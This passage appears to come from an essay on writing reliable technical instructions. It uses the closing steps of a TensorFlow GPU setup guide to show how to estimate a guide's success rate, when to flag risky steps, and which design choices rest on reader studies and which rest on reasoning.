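> 8. Run `python -c "import tensorflow as tf; print(tf.config.list_physical_devices('GPU'))"`. The list should include your card.
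>
> If either test still fails after one repair, or the list in step 8 is empty, stop and ask on the TensorFlow forum before reinstalling anything. Include the name of your card and the output of steps 6 to 8.

The figure of 9 in 10 is invented, but the calculation behind it shows how to combine the numbers. Suppose steps 6 and 7 each succeed 92% of the time and the other six 99%, given that all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying all eight rates gives 80%. If the tests reveal 90% of the faults in steps 6 and 7 and readers repair 80% of those, each of these two steps eventually succeeds about 98% of the time, and the whole guide works 90% of the time. The figure for a real guide should come from people who have followed it.

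The flagging rule picks out steps 6 and 7 if the tests take two minutes each and save an hour of tracing a fault back from an empty list in step 8. Each of the other steps has a 1% chance of error, too low to justify a flag. No step should destroy data, so none needs a warning for that reason.

Experiments support some of these choices indirectly. The betting studies support giving one overall figure instead of eight separate ones. Kim and colleagues' results support the first-person hedge in step 6, and the study of programmers supports using a few well-placed marks. The tests after the marked steps and the instruction to stop and ask are based on reasoning about trade-offs and recovery, not on trials with readers. The instructions include a stopping point because repeated repairs can add new faults and make the original one harder to find. The limit of one repair per test is a guess, and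 a guide for experienced users could allow more.
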